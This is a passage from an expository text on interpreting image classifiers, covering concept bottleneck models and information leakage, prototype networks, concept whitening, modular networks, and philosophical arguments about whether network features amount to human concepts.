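| Outputs for altered images | That a particular cue changes the answer, and by how much | Cues that nobody thought of altering | There is a named suspect that the auditor can add or remove |
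| Heat maps | Which regions deserve a test | Cues without a location, and which property of a region matters | Only for choosing what to test next |
| Internal features | Which concepts the units or directions seem to match, and which of them contribute to a class | Features spread over several units, or with no name | For finding suspects and comparing networks, but not for declaring a fault corrected |

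Winkler and colleagues could detect the effect of surgical ink from the classifier's outputs alone, because they knew which cue to vary and had images of the same spots without ink. Outputs would also be enough to reject the X-ray classifiers, because their failure at new hospitals justifies not using them, whatever the cause. But outputs had not revealed the source tag, which nobody noticed until heat maps highlighted the corner of the photograph.

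Examining internal features is most useful when the auditor has no particular cue to suspect, or wants to know how the network arrives at its answers. But it requires the network's weights, which a company may refuse to share, and the auditor must still test any suspected cue on altered images.

Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which radiologists cannot do. The networks often succeeded even on heavily blurred or cropped images, and the researchers could not trace the ability to any one part of the body or known physical difference. A classifier trained to detect a disease might or might not use the same information. An auditor could not test this by removing the cue from the images, because nobody knows what the cue is.

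## Classifiers built around named concepts

The methods so far look for subtasks that people can understand in networks that were free to learn any steps that worked. A designer can instead require a network to use such subtasks. For Burrell's digits, the designer would label every training image with answers to questions such as "is there a closed loop?" and train the network to predict those answers before it predicts the digit. If the network then classified digits well, that would show that strokes are good enough subtasks for classifying digits, but not that Burrell's own network used them.

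### Concept bottlenecks

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built classifiers of this kind from two functions:

ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ)

The network g turns the image x into a list of concept scores ĉ, and f turns those scores into the answer ŷ. Since f never receives the image, everything it knows has to pass through the scores, which form the bottleneck. Each training image needs a label for every concept as well as the usual label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two functions:

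- Independent training teaches g to predict the concepts from images, and separately teaches f to predict the label from the true concepts.
- Sequential training teaches g first and then trains f on g's predictions, so f can adapt to g's mistakes.
- Joint training adjusts both together to minimise the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. A small λ favours getting the label right over getting the concepts right.

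The experiments used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 attributes such as wing colour. They also used 36,369 knee X-rays, where the task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten signs, such as bone spurs. The knee errors in the table are root mean squared errors, measured in grades.

| Network | Wrong species | Error in knee grade | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
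| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 | 3.4% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 | 3.4% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 | 9.3%, using probes |

On knees, the bottlenecks did at least as well as the ordinary network, and the sequential one matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. On birds, their error rates were 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points higher. A network that learned to predict the attributes but did not have to rely on them got only 16.2 per cent of species wrong. So the extra errors on birds come from the bottleneck rather than from learning the attributes.

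Linear probes could read the attributes from the ordinary bird network, but with almost three times as many errors (last column). The network evidently carried a good deal of information about wing colours and beak shapes without storing each one cleanly along a direction.

Bottlenecks also made fewer errors when backgrounds were misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of scene for training and shuffled the scenes for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7 per cent of the birds, compared with 48.2 per cent for the joint bottleneck. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so during training that attribute appeared against many backgrounds, which made the background a weaker clue to the attribute than to the species. The bottleneck's error rate was still more than twice its usual one, so named concepts gave only partial protection against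 relying on backgrounds.

### Correcting a concept

A person who disagrees with a concept score can overwrite it and have f recalculate the answer. Suppose f computes a digit's score as 2a + b, where a is the score for a bar and b is the score for a loop. An image of this digit contains both shapes, but g outputs a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. The digit's score is therefore 1.9, and the classifier wrongly picks another digit, whose score of 2.3 does not depend on the loop. If someone sees the loop and sets b to 1, the correct digit's score rises to 2.8 and the classifier picks it.

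Correcting two of the ten knee signs reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For birds, a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes. These simulations used the recorded labels in place of a person who never makes a mistake, so they show what corrections could achieve at best.

Independent training gave the lowest knee error when all ten signs were corrected, because its f had learned from the true concepts. The choice of λ mattered more than the training method. In a joint knee network with λ = 0.01, replacing the scores with the true values slightly increased the error, so the scores must have represented something different from what their names suggested.

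### Scores that carry extra information

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) exposed the problem in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* by training knee bottlenecks with only one concept each. The true value of a single concept predicts the grade poorly, with an error between 0.59 and 0.80 depending on the concept. The jointly trained networks with one concept had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten. A score labelled "bone spur" therefore carried much more information about the grade than the presence of a bone spur could.

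Researchers call this leakage, and it can happen even when all the concept predictions are correct. Suppose the right answer is still 2a + b, but only the bar has a label, so the bottleneck has a single score.

| Image | Bar label | Bar score | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shape | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loop only | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Bar only | 1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Bar and loop | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If any score above 0.5 counts as a bar, the score is always right. But f can also learn to read 0.2 as "loop only" and 1 as "both", so it gets every answer right by using a shape that the bottleneck has no score for. Correcting a score can then make the answer wrong. If someone confirms the bar in the third image by changing its score from 0.8 to 1, the answer changes from the correct 2 to 3.

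Margeloiu and colleagues blamed joint training, which rewards g for passing on anything that helps f. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage without that reward. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained g on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both labels were 0 for every image, so they held no information about whether a digit was odd or even. Yet a second network, trained afterwards on g's scores alone, told odd digits from even ones with 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The scores vary with the shape of the digit even when the label is always 0, and f can use that variation.

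Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to f would remove the hidden information in the table above, but yes-or-no answers can still carry it if there are enough of them. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount about the digits. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) likewise describes leakage with binary concepts as weaker but still present, and classes it as a form of shortcut learning.

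*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes the problem to the training objective. Training a score to predict a concept ensures that it contains the concept, but doesn't keep other information out. A true bottleneck would need a penalty for that extra information. The penalty can reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, because f then loses information it needs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that some designs explicitly give f a second path from the image, and that removing this path can substantially reduce accuracy. Keeping it makes corrections to the scores less reliable, because f may still get the original concept from the image.

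### Concepts read from the wrong place

Margeloiu and colleagues also made heat maps for individual bird attributes. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the legs. The researchers suspected that heat-map methods might be badly suited to concept scores, so the maps alone are weak evidence.

The way Koh and colleagues prepared the bird labels is another reason to doubt that the network finds each attribute by looking at the matching body part. A single crowdworker, who was not a bird expert, had labelled each photograph, and workers often disagreed over shades such as red and reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species and gave every bird of that species the same attributes. A network can then get "leg colour" right by recognising the species from its head. This reverses the usual order, in which attributes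 are used to identify the species. It also explains why the maps looked wrong under independent training, where g was not trained to improve f's predictions. The knee labels don't have this problem, because radiologists assessed each X-ray separately.

### Concepts from language models

Before filtering, the bird collection has 312 attribute labels per photograph, or nearly 3.7 million in total. Most tasks have no such labels. Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues introduced a method that doesn't need them in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023). A language model lists concepts that might help to recognise each class, and CLIP scores how well each concept fits each training image. A layer of the classifier then learns to reproduce those scores. The method made concept bottlenecks practical for ImageNet, where accuracy was about 72 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50.

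Accuracy is weak evidence that a classifier relies on the listed concepts, though. Divyansh Srivastava, Ge Yan and Tsui-Wei Weng showed in *VLG-CBM* (2024) that bottlenecks with randomly chosen concepts can be about as accurate as the leading ones. With hundreds of finely graded scores, f can reconstruct much of the original activations regardless of which concepts the scores are named after. They therefore recommended comparing bottlenecks only when each answer depends on a handful of concepts.

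*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a classifier that raised its score for "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". To detect this, the paper checks whether the learned scores predict the label better than the true concepts do, starting with the concepts that should matter least to the label. If they do, other information has leaked into the scores. But the test needs the true concepts, so anyone who used a language model to avoid labelling images still has to label some of them to run it.

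*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares leakage across designs, measured as how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than the true concept does, averaged over all concepts. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, while a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one score, scored 0.098. A third design, the ECBM, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. Low leakage is useful only if the classifier uses its concepts. Each design's figure comes from a single training run.

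*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) addresses the two requirements together. Its network, f-CBM, has a penalty for leakage and a more flexible f. The paper reports that f-CBM achieves the best balance so far among accuracy, correct concepts and low leakage, and that earlier methods usually improved either the concepts or the leakage at the expense of accuracy.

### Prototypes

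A classifier can also explain itself by pointing to examples, which needs no concept labels at all. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed a network called ProtoPNet that compares parts of an image with prototypes, small patches taken from the training photographs:

1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid, with a list of activations at each position.
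2. Each prototype is a list of the same length. The network measures its distance d from every position and converts the smallest distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant.
3. A final layer multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up to give a score for each class.

During training, the network replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a photograph of the same class, so that people can look at it. For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the similarity was 6.5 for a prototype of the head and 4.4 for a prototype of the wing. If both prototypes had a weight of 1, they would add 10.9 to the woodpecker's score.

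On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below an ordinary network's to 2.9 points above it, depending on which convolutional layers it used. ProtoPNet's comparison with prototypes produces its answer, unlike an explanation added afterwards. But a prototype has no name, and people can't tell from a patch showing a striped wing whether the stripes, the colour or the feather edges caused the match. A position in the grid can also receive information from well outside the patch that people see.

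*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such explanations help people, with nearly 1,000 participants. It covered ProtoPNet, the related network ProtoTree, BagNet, and Grad-CAM heat maps. In one task, participants saw four possible answers for an image, each with its explanation but without the class name, and had to pick the correct one. They were right only about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Participants also found 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong answers convincing. Both figures summarise the study's general findings, not the results for prototypes alone. For the two prototype networks, the networks' measure of similarity also differed from the participants' judgements.

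*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study asked people for overly fine ratings and hid the networks' similarity values. The objection is reasonable, but the full explanations may be no easier to understand. ProtoPNet has 2,000 prototypes for the 200 bird species. ProtoTree, which checks for one prototype at each decision point, has 511 decision points, and its complete reasoning overwhelmed participants in pilot tests. Søgaard's argument that size causes opacity applies here, even though people can follow each step.

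### Concept whitening

The earlier rotation test showed that a random rotation of a layer's axes makes its units harder to interpret without changing the answers. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, turned this freedom to advantage by choosing a rotation that lines the units up with concepts. If z is the list of activations in a layer and μ is its average, the layer's new output is

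Qᵀ W(z − μ)

W whitens the activations, making them uncorrelated and giving them equal variance. Q is a rotation, chosen so that example images of "bed" score highly on one unit, images of "person" on another, and so on. The examples can come from a separate collection, so the main training set doesn't need concept labels. After one more pass through the training data, scene classifiers with this layer were within one percentage point of their original accuracy.

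In the mixed bar-and-loop network, this procedure would recover both shapes exactly if bars and loops were equally common and occurred independently. It could not do so if they usually occurred together, because the shapes would then be correlated and whitening forces the two units to be uncorrelated. This is a serious limitation for photographs, where wheels and windows tend to appear together.

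The name attached to a unit can mislead in other ways. In an early layer, the "airplane" unit responded to white or grey objects on a blue background. Mahinpei and colleagues found that they could predict any of three concepts, each a digit, from any of the whitened units, including those assigned to a different digit. Whitening doesn't prevent this, because uncorrelated units can still be statistically dependent. The method's inventors claim only that the concepts line up with the axes, not that the network has to use them as intermediate steps.

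### Networks made of modules

In the designs described so far, people can follow at most the last step of a classification. *Transparency by Design* (Mascharka, Tran and colleagues, 2018) presents TbD-net, which makes a whole chain of steps visible for a different task. It answers questions about pictures, such as "What color is the cube to the right of the large metal sphere?" One network translates the question into a sequence of subtasks, called a program, and a small module carries out each one.

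For this question, a chain of modules finds objects that are large, metal and spherical. Another module shifts attention to everything to the right of the sphere, the next picks out the cube, and the last extracts its colour. Until that last step, each module passes on only a mask, a map with a number between 0 and 1 at every position, so a person can check the work at each stage. The rules for combining masks are explicit. At each position, "and" takes the smaller of the two numbers and "or" takes the larger, so if the numbers are 0.9 and 0.2, "and" gives 0.2 and "or" gives 0.9.

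TbD-net answered 99.1 per cent of the questions correctly on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple objects. During development, the masks showed stray activity in the background, and the team used them to improve an earlier version that had scored 98.7 per cent.

This design builds in composition, but only between modules. The module that finds metal things is an ordinary small network, which works on features from a 101-layer residual network trained in the usual way. The method also depends on someone knowing the right steps. Mascharka and colleagues trained the modules on correct programs supplied with CLEVR's 700,000 training questions. A photograph labelled "mud turtle" has no such program, and there may be many equally good ways to recognise the animal.

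### What the designs secure

The designs demand different kinds of labels and guarantee different things in return.

| Design | Extra labels | Detection | Use | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Every concept in every training image, from people or from a model | Testable against the labels, but possibly based on other cues | The answer depends on the scores, including anything that leaks into them | From concepts to label only |
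| ProtoPNet | None | Of patches without names | The answer depends on the similarities | From prototypes to label only |
| Concept whitening | Example images for each concept | Encouraged, less reliable in early layers | Not required | Not required |
| TbD-net | A program for each training question | Visible in the masks | Later modules have to work with the masks they receive | Between modules, but not inside them |

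None of the designs in the table shows how its network gets from pixels to a concept. A bottleneck network may recognise a bone spur using blobs as strange as Burrell's. Koh and colleagues' knee network also used three layers to get from the ten signs to a grade, so that step was less transparent than a weighted sum.

Labels cost money, and the need for them also limits which concepts a model can use. Koh and colleagues dropped eight of the 18 recorded knee signs, including cysts, because they were too rare to learn. A bottleneck cannot officially use a sign that is not on its list, even if that sign is important for a particular patient.

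### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), who also helped to develop ProtoPNet and concept whitening, makes the case for accepting these drawbacks in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that explaining an opaque model after the fact perpetuates bad practice and can do great harm, and that people should design models that are interpretable from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) puts the burden of proof on those who favor opaque models. It questions whether such a model is ever necessary for a high-stakes decision, and objects that most people never try to build an interpretable one. It counts handwriting recognition as a low-stakes task, so this argument would not apply to Burrell's digits.

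These results do not support a fixed trade-off between performance and transparency, although Wan and colleagues say that general surveys of the field agree there is a trade-off. The knee bottlenecks lost no accuracy, while the bird bottlenecks lost several points. This is probably in part because radiologists already use those ten signs to assign the knee grade, whereas a bird's species does not depend on the colours a crowdworker lists.

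Another reply is that accuracy can be enough if people test it properly. Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors rightly rely on drugs that work in trials even when nobody knows how they work. But the COVID-19 classifiers did well on test images from familiar sources and failed at new hospitals, so this reply depends on how good the trials are.

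Leakage is a harder objection for Rudin to answer, because it affects models that were supposed to need no explanation afterwards. Researchers needed tests with single-concept networks, deleted digits and heat maps to discover that concept scores did not measure the concepts they were named after. A hospital that buys a bottleneck classifier would still need to audit it, for example by checking whether the "bone spur" score changes when someone edits the spur out of an X-ray. The hospital would at least know which properties to test, whereas auditors of an ordinary network have to guess.

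## Whether a matching feature amounts to a concept

Editing a bone spur out of an X-ray can show whether a "bone spur" score depends on bone spurs, but it can't settle whether the network has the concept of a bone spur as a radiologist does. So far, "concept" has meant a category that people use and can name. Philosophers also ask what it takes to possess a concept, and having a feature that is active at the right times may be far from enough.

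### Criteria for a wheel detector

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they claim that a brain region represents faces. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the evidence for such claims by four properties. A response is sensitive to something if it carries information about it, and specific if it changes mostly when that thing changes. It is invariant if it ignores other conditions, such as lighting, and functional if later processing uses it. Sensitivity is a fraction:

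sensitivity = I(s; r)/H(s)

H(s) is the uncertainty about s, which here is whether an image contains a wheel. I(s; r) is how much knowing the response r reduces that uncertainty. Both are in bits. Specificity compares the same reduction with H(r), the total variation in the response.

Suppose a vehicle classifier has a unit whose activation is 2 or 3 when an image contains a wheel and 0 or 1 when it doesn't, with the higher value of each pair occurring in bright images. If half the images contain wheels and half are bright, and the two properties are independent, then H(s) is 1 bit and H(r) is 2 bits. The activation always shows whether there is a wheel, so I(s; r) is 1 bit. The unit's sensitivity is therefore 1, the maximum, but its specificity is only 1/2, because brightness accounts for half of its entropy. The unit can still serve as a wheel detector, since a later unit can separate images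 with wheels from those without by applying a threshold of 1.5.

It would be more serious if the unit responded to something that merely accompanies wheels. Pohl and colleagues give the example of a researcher who looks for a brain response to the ripeness of apples but uses a variety that is red when ripe, and so mistakes a response to redness for one to ripeness. Roads could cause the same confusion about wheels. Suppose that, out of 100 photographs, 45 show wheels on a road, 5 show wheels elsewhere, 5 show an empty road and 45 show neither. A unit that detected only roads would be right about wheels 90 times, and its sensitivity to wheels would be about 0.53. But its activation would never change among the photographs with roads, or among those without, so within either group it would carry no information about wheels. A researcher who didn't think of roads would not separate the photographs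 this way.

A unit can also respond perfectly to wheels without affecting the classifier's output. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, find that some researchers require a representation only to carry information, while others require the information to be usable, or actually used. If carrying information is enough, the pixels of a photograph already represent wheels. If the information must be usable, the unit qualifies because a simple threshold on its response can detect wheels. If the information must be used, the classifier's score for "car" must depend on the unit's response.

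None of these criteria explains how the unit could be wrong. A person who mistakes a round clock for a wheel is wrong because the thought was about a wheel. If a clock activates the unit, one could say that the unit wrongly signalled a wheel or that it correctly signalled a round object with a rim. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Training labels provide a standard of correctness for output units, but no label specifies what a hidden unit should respond to. One could try to get a standard from the unit's effects, since a unit that raises the car score will cause errors when it responds to clocks. But the same errors would occur if the unit was supposed to detect tyres, so its effects don't single out wheels.

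In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) adds that concepts must be connected to one another. He draws on Newen and Bartels's account of the parrot Alex, who could say whether unfamiliar objects had the same colour or shape. On this account, having the concept "red" requires a contrasting concept, such as "green", and at least two concepts of another kind, such as "round" and "square", that can combine with either colour. "Wheel" might need a contrast such as "sledge runner", and properties such as "wooden" and "metal" that apply to both. Concepts must also be available when their objects are absent, as when someone thinks about a missing wheel. A unit in an ordinary classifier responds only to its current input image, so it would fail this requirement however well it detected wheels.

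Researchers can test some of these demands. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turned conditions proposed by the philosopher Jerry Fodor into experiments on five image networks. They generated pictures in 18 classes, each combining a layout, a shape and a type of outline, such as ovals with fuzzy edges arranged in a ring. One test checked whether a probe trained to detect "ring" in some classes could also detect it in others. Another checked whether the other properties could still be read from the activations after one was removed. The networks did well on both tests.

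Removing a property should also spoil the predictions that depend on it and leave other predictions unchanged. The networks failed this test, but Lovering and Pavlick treat the question as open because they removed only the most prominent direction for each property, and information about it may have remained elsewhere.

### Freiesleben's argument

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets a lower standard. Part of a model represents a concept if it is active for instances of the concept, and if removing or manipulating it takes away or changes the concept's role in the prediction. He uses this definition to examine a line of reasoning that he considers common in machine learning:

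1. Networks can do tasks that only people could do in the past.
2. People rely on concepts to do these tasks.
3. To do the same tasks, networks must have developed the same concepts.
4. Networks store these concepts in identifiable parts, such as single units.

Freiesleben accepts that networks work well because he finds the practical evidence strong, though the standard theorems of learning theory don't guarantee it. He doesn't examine step 2, since he sets aside the question of how people store and process concepts.

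Step 3 does not follow, because there may be several ways to do a task. A network that separates sweaters from shoes could use cues that people use, such as shape or shoelaces. It could also use textures that people ignore, or accidents of the data set, such as the background. Freiesleben thinks networks use a mixture. Parts of a network trained for one task often work well in another, which would be unlikely if they had learned only accidents. TCAV results suggest that some of what networks learn matches human concepts, such as the colours of fire engines, while adversarial examples suggest that networks also use patterns people don't. He therefore accepts only that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. Even this may rely too much on TCAV, which gave the wrong answer about loops in the simple bar-and-loop network.

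Freiesleben finds the evidence for step 4 very weak for single units. Synthetic images vary with the starting image, and people tend to see familiar things in them. In Network Dissection, even the best examples had an IoU of only about 0.3. Only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit in a ResNet, while 37 units matched "airplane". Removing a unit from a network reduced performance on a class by about 8 per cent on average. Freiesleben infers from this that removing all 37 airplane units would probably make the ResNet only slightly worse at detecting airplanes.

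That inference is doubtful, because the 37 units may partly duplicate one another. In the VGG-16 scene classifier, removing a class's 20 most important units together almost destroyed the network's ability to recognise that class. This result fits Freiesleben's doubts about single units but not his prediction for the group.

His standard for single units is also unclear. His definition requires that removing a unit change the concept's role in the prediction. Removing AlexNet's waterfall unit does this, since it lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. But at the end of the chapter he asks for units whose removal "destroys" that role, and the waterfall unit probably doesn't meet that stricter requirement.

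In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, a critique of research on explaining AI systems, Freiesleben and König (2023) call it a misconception that networks learn human concepts without training that explicitly forces them to. One of their reasons is that methods such as dropout, which switches off random units during training, discourage networks from relying on individual units. This makes a network less likely to have exactly one unit per concept, but a concept could still exist as a direction across many units, and dropout might even encourage several units for the same concept. They also argue that removing a unit that seems to represent wings barely affects how a network classifies birds, but that could be because other units also represent wings.

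Their best argument is that people share concepts because they have to communicate and deal with many different tasks, whereas a classifier usually has one task and can often solve it with a shortcut. This applies less to CLIP, which learned from captions that people wrote. Yet in the experiments, human observers agreed less about CLIP's features than about those of a similar model trained on category labels. Learning from language therefore doesn't guarantee features that people can easily name.

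### Functional concept proxies

Boge agrees that networks develop something that can function like a concept, but he doubts that it is one. He calls it a functional concept proxy, which has the same causal roles as a concept in a given set of tasks, but not in some task outside that set. The wheel unit might do all that the concept "wheel" does when people sort photographs of vehicles, but it wouldn't lead anyone to conclude that a cart parked on a slope could roll away.

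The definition is deliberately permissive. Boge says that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for "person". The door's designers put that proxy there, whereas networks can develop proxies during training. A proxy also doesn't have to be an interpretable unit, and good performance can be enough reason to infer that a network has a proxy. Boge's view is therefore compatible with Freiesleben's doubts about single units, but saying that a network has a proxy reveals little about how the network works inside.

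A network that generates pictures provides better evidence. In a 2018 study that Boge discusses, Bau and colleagues removed units that matched trees, and trees became rarer in the generated pictures. Other units produced faults, such as greyish-violet smudges. Boge argues that a person would never learn to connect beds with smudges, so the network had learned correlations between patterns of pixels and not the concept of a bed. This isn't conclusive, because a clumsy painter who knows what a bed is can also leave smudges on a picture of one. Removing the faulty units also improved the pictures, which suggests that the network's features for beds did not depend on those units.

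Boge's stronger argument is about what he calls plasticity. A child who learns about steering wheels and water wheels can connect them with the concept "wheel" they already have. A trained classifier has a fixed set of units and was usually trained for a single objective, which Boge considers too narrow to produce this flexibility. He allows that systems that take several kinds of input could have a better claim to concepts. Many image models now also process text, so this qualification matters more than when he wrote.

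### The Actually Smart Hans problem

Clever Hans succeeded through cues that were useless outside his usual situation. Boge worries about the opposite case, in which a network succeeds through features that are reliable and scientifically valuable but that nobody has a concept for. He calls this the Actually Smart Hans problem.

His clearest illustration is SciNet, a network that Iten and colleagues trained to predict a pendulum's position from its earlier positions. They made all the information pass through three units. One unit tracked the damping constant and another tracked the spring constant, which are the two quantities in the physicists' equation. The third was barely active. But the researchers could recognise these quantities only because they already knew which ones to compare with the activations. If SciNet had found an unfamiliar quantity, its meaning might not have been clear.

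This would be a case of w-opacity that is particularly hard to resolve, because nobody would know which property to remove from the data. Boge thinks the problem is worse if the network has only a proxy for a concept, since a system with real concepts might be able to explain them.

He thinks the problem is likely to occur but does not identify a definite case. Part of his evidence comes from non-robust features, which could be artefacts instead of discoveries. The networks that predicted patients' self-reported race from X-rays may come closer to a definite case, because researchers could not identify the cue the networks used. But the cue might be a mixture of many faint but familiar differences, in which case people would already have the concept and lack only a way to measure it.

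### Abstraction and emergent categories

Buckner (2018) is more optimistic in *Empiricism without magic*. Empiricist philosophers hold that people form general ideas by abstracting from experience, but critics complain that they never adequately explained how. Buckner argues that convolutional networks provide an explanation through what he calls transformational abstraction, in which the layers repeatedly convert an image into formats less affected by irrelevant variation. For example, shared weights and pooling allow a wheel to produce much the same activation wherever it appears in the image. In Pohl and colleagues' terms, the response becomes more invariant while remaining sensitive to wheels.

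An old objection to empiricist theories is that they are circular, because learning what wheels have in common seems to require already knowing which things are wheels. People avoid this problem for a classifier's output categories by labeling the images. Nobody provides labels for a hidden wheel unit, so the network may group objects by whatever similarities help with the final task. The resulting groups could match the human category or only partly overlap with it. Freiesleben notes that Buckner does not claim that networks store their abstractions in single units or that the abstractions are human concepts, so the two disagree less than it might seem.

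Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, rejects a stronger claim in Buckner's account, that networks build abstract concepts from pixels, lines, angles and shapes. Every deep network computes each layer from the one before, but this does not show that either layer stands for anything in the world. Duede thinks the dispute comes partly from two senses of "representation". In the functional sense, a representation is a pattern of activity that affects behaviour, and networks have such patterns. In the relational sense, part of a model stands for part of what it models. Duede compares networks to highly idealised scientific models, whose inputs and outputs have clear meanings although many of their internal parts do not.

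Duede's assessment of the empirical evidence for composition concentrates on heat maps, which are easy to doubt. The curve circuit in InceptionV1 is stronger evidence, because researchers rebuilt it by hand from a stated rule. This supports Buckner's account in the case of curves. The evidence for wheels and cars is weaker, since nobody has reported a comparable reconstruction of the car circuit.

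López-Rubio argues in *Throwing light on black boxes* that networks develop visual categories that nobody taught them, because these are useful intermediate steps. One example is the scene classifier's airplane unit, which had no matching training label. But Freiesleben points out that López-Rubio leaves open whether such categories are proper concepts, with standards of correctness that people can agree on. Without such standards, the unit may still respond to airplanes and be useful, but it is unclear what would count as an error.

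### Symbolic concepts as combinations of parts

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, make an empirical case that networks encode a small number of concepts. They define a concept as a set of input parts that affects the output when all the parts appear together. For wheels and windows, the effect is

I = v(both) − v(wheels only) − v(windows only) + v(neither)

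where v is the output when only the named parts are visible. For the earlier car feature that requires both parts, I is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. For the one that needs only one of them, I is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The measure can therefore distinguish two features to which integrated gradients gave identical credits.

The effects of all possible sets of parts always add up to the output, whatever the network has learned. Li and Zhang therefore looked for other signs that the sets reflected something the network had learned. Typically, only about 20 to 80 sets had a noticeable effect on a given output. Within a category, a list of 30 to 100 sets usually covered at least 60 per cent of the important ones. Networks trained separately for the same task shared between 50 and 95 per cent of their important sets, depending on the cut-off, compared with less than 5 per cent for random sets. The sets were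 less stable when the training data had many wrong labels or a lot of noise. Networks that could separate birds from backgrounds by colour alone made little use of combinations of image regions.

These regularities are real, but "concept" is a generous name for them. In the experiment on motorbikes, the parts came from existing annotations, so people had already defined parts such as the front wheel. One recurring set, made up of the light, the front wheel and the middle of the frame, has no ordinary name. The method also uses only the network's outputs, so it would find the same sets in the legible and mixed versions of the bar-and-loop network. It can show that an answer depends on a combination of parts, but not that the network has a feature for any of those parts. Li and Zhang acknowledge that it is hard to call these sets an essential explanation of a network.

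### Disagreements about facts and standards

Experiments can settle some of these disagreements, but others depend on what people require of a concept.

| Question | Type | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Could the ResNet still recognise airplanes without its 37 airplane units? | Fact | Removing all 37 and testing on new images |
| How much harm must removing a unit do before the unit counts as representing a concept? | Standard | A threshold chosen before the experiment |
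| Does the wheel unit respond to wheels or to roads? | Fact | Images that show one without the other |
| Does a concept have to be available when its object is absent? | Standard | A theory of what concepts are for |
| Does the network build its car feature from features for wheels and windows? | Fact | A stated rule, tested by replacing the original units with ones built from it |
| Do networks use reliable features for which people have no concept? | Both | A feature that recurs across networks and data sets, and agreement on what counts as lacking a concept |

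Boge and López-Rubio could agree on every measurement of the airplane unit and still disagree about whether it amounts to a concept. Freiesleben's dispute with the researchers who studied InceptionV1's circuits is more factual, because it is partly about how closely units match concepts and the effects of removing units.

Baker and colleagues want researchers to choose a notion of representation that suits their investigation. For example, an auditor who wants to know why a car score rose needs to find out what the wheel unit responds to and whether the score depends on that unit. The auditor does not need to know whether the network could think about a missing wheel. That ability matters to someone who claims that the network understands wheels as people do, because detecting wheels in photographs is not enough to support that claim.
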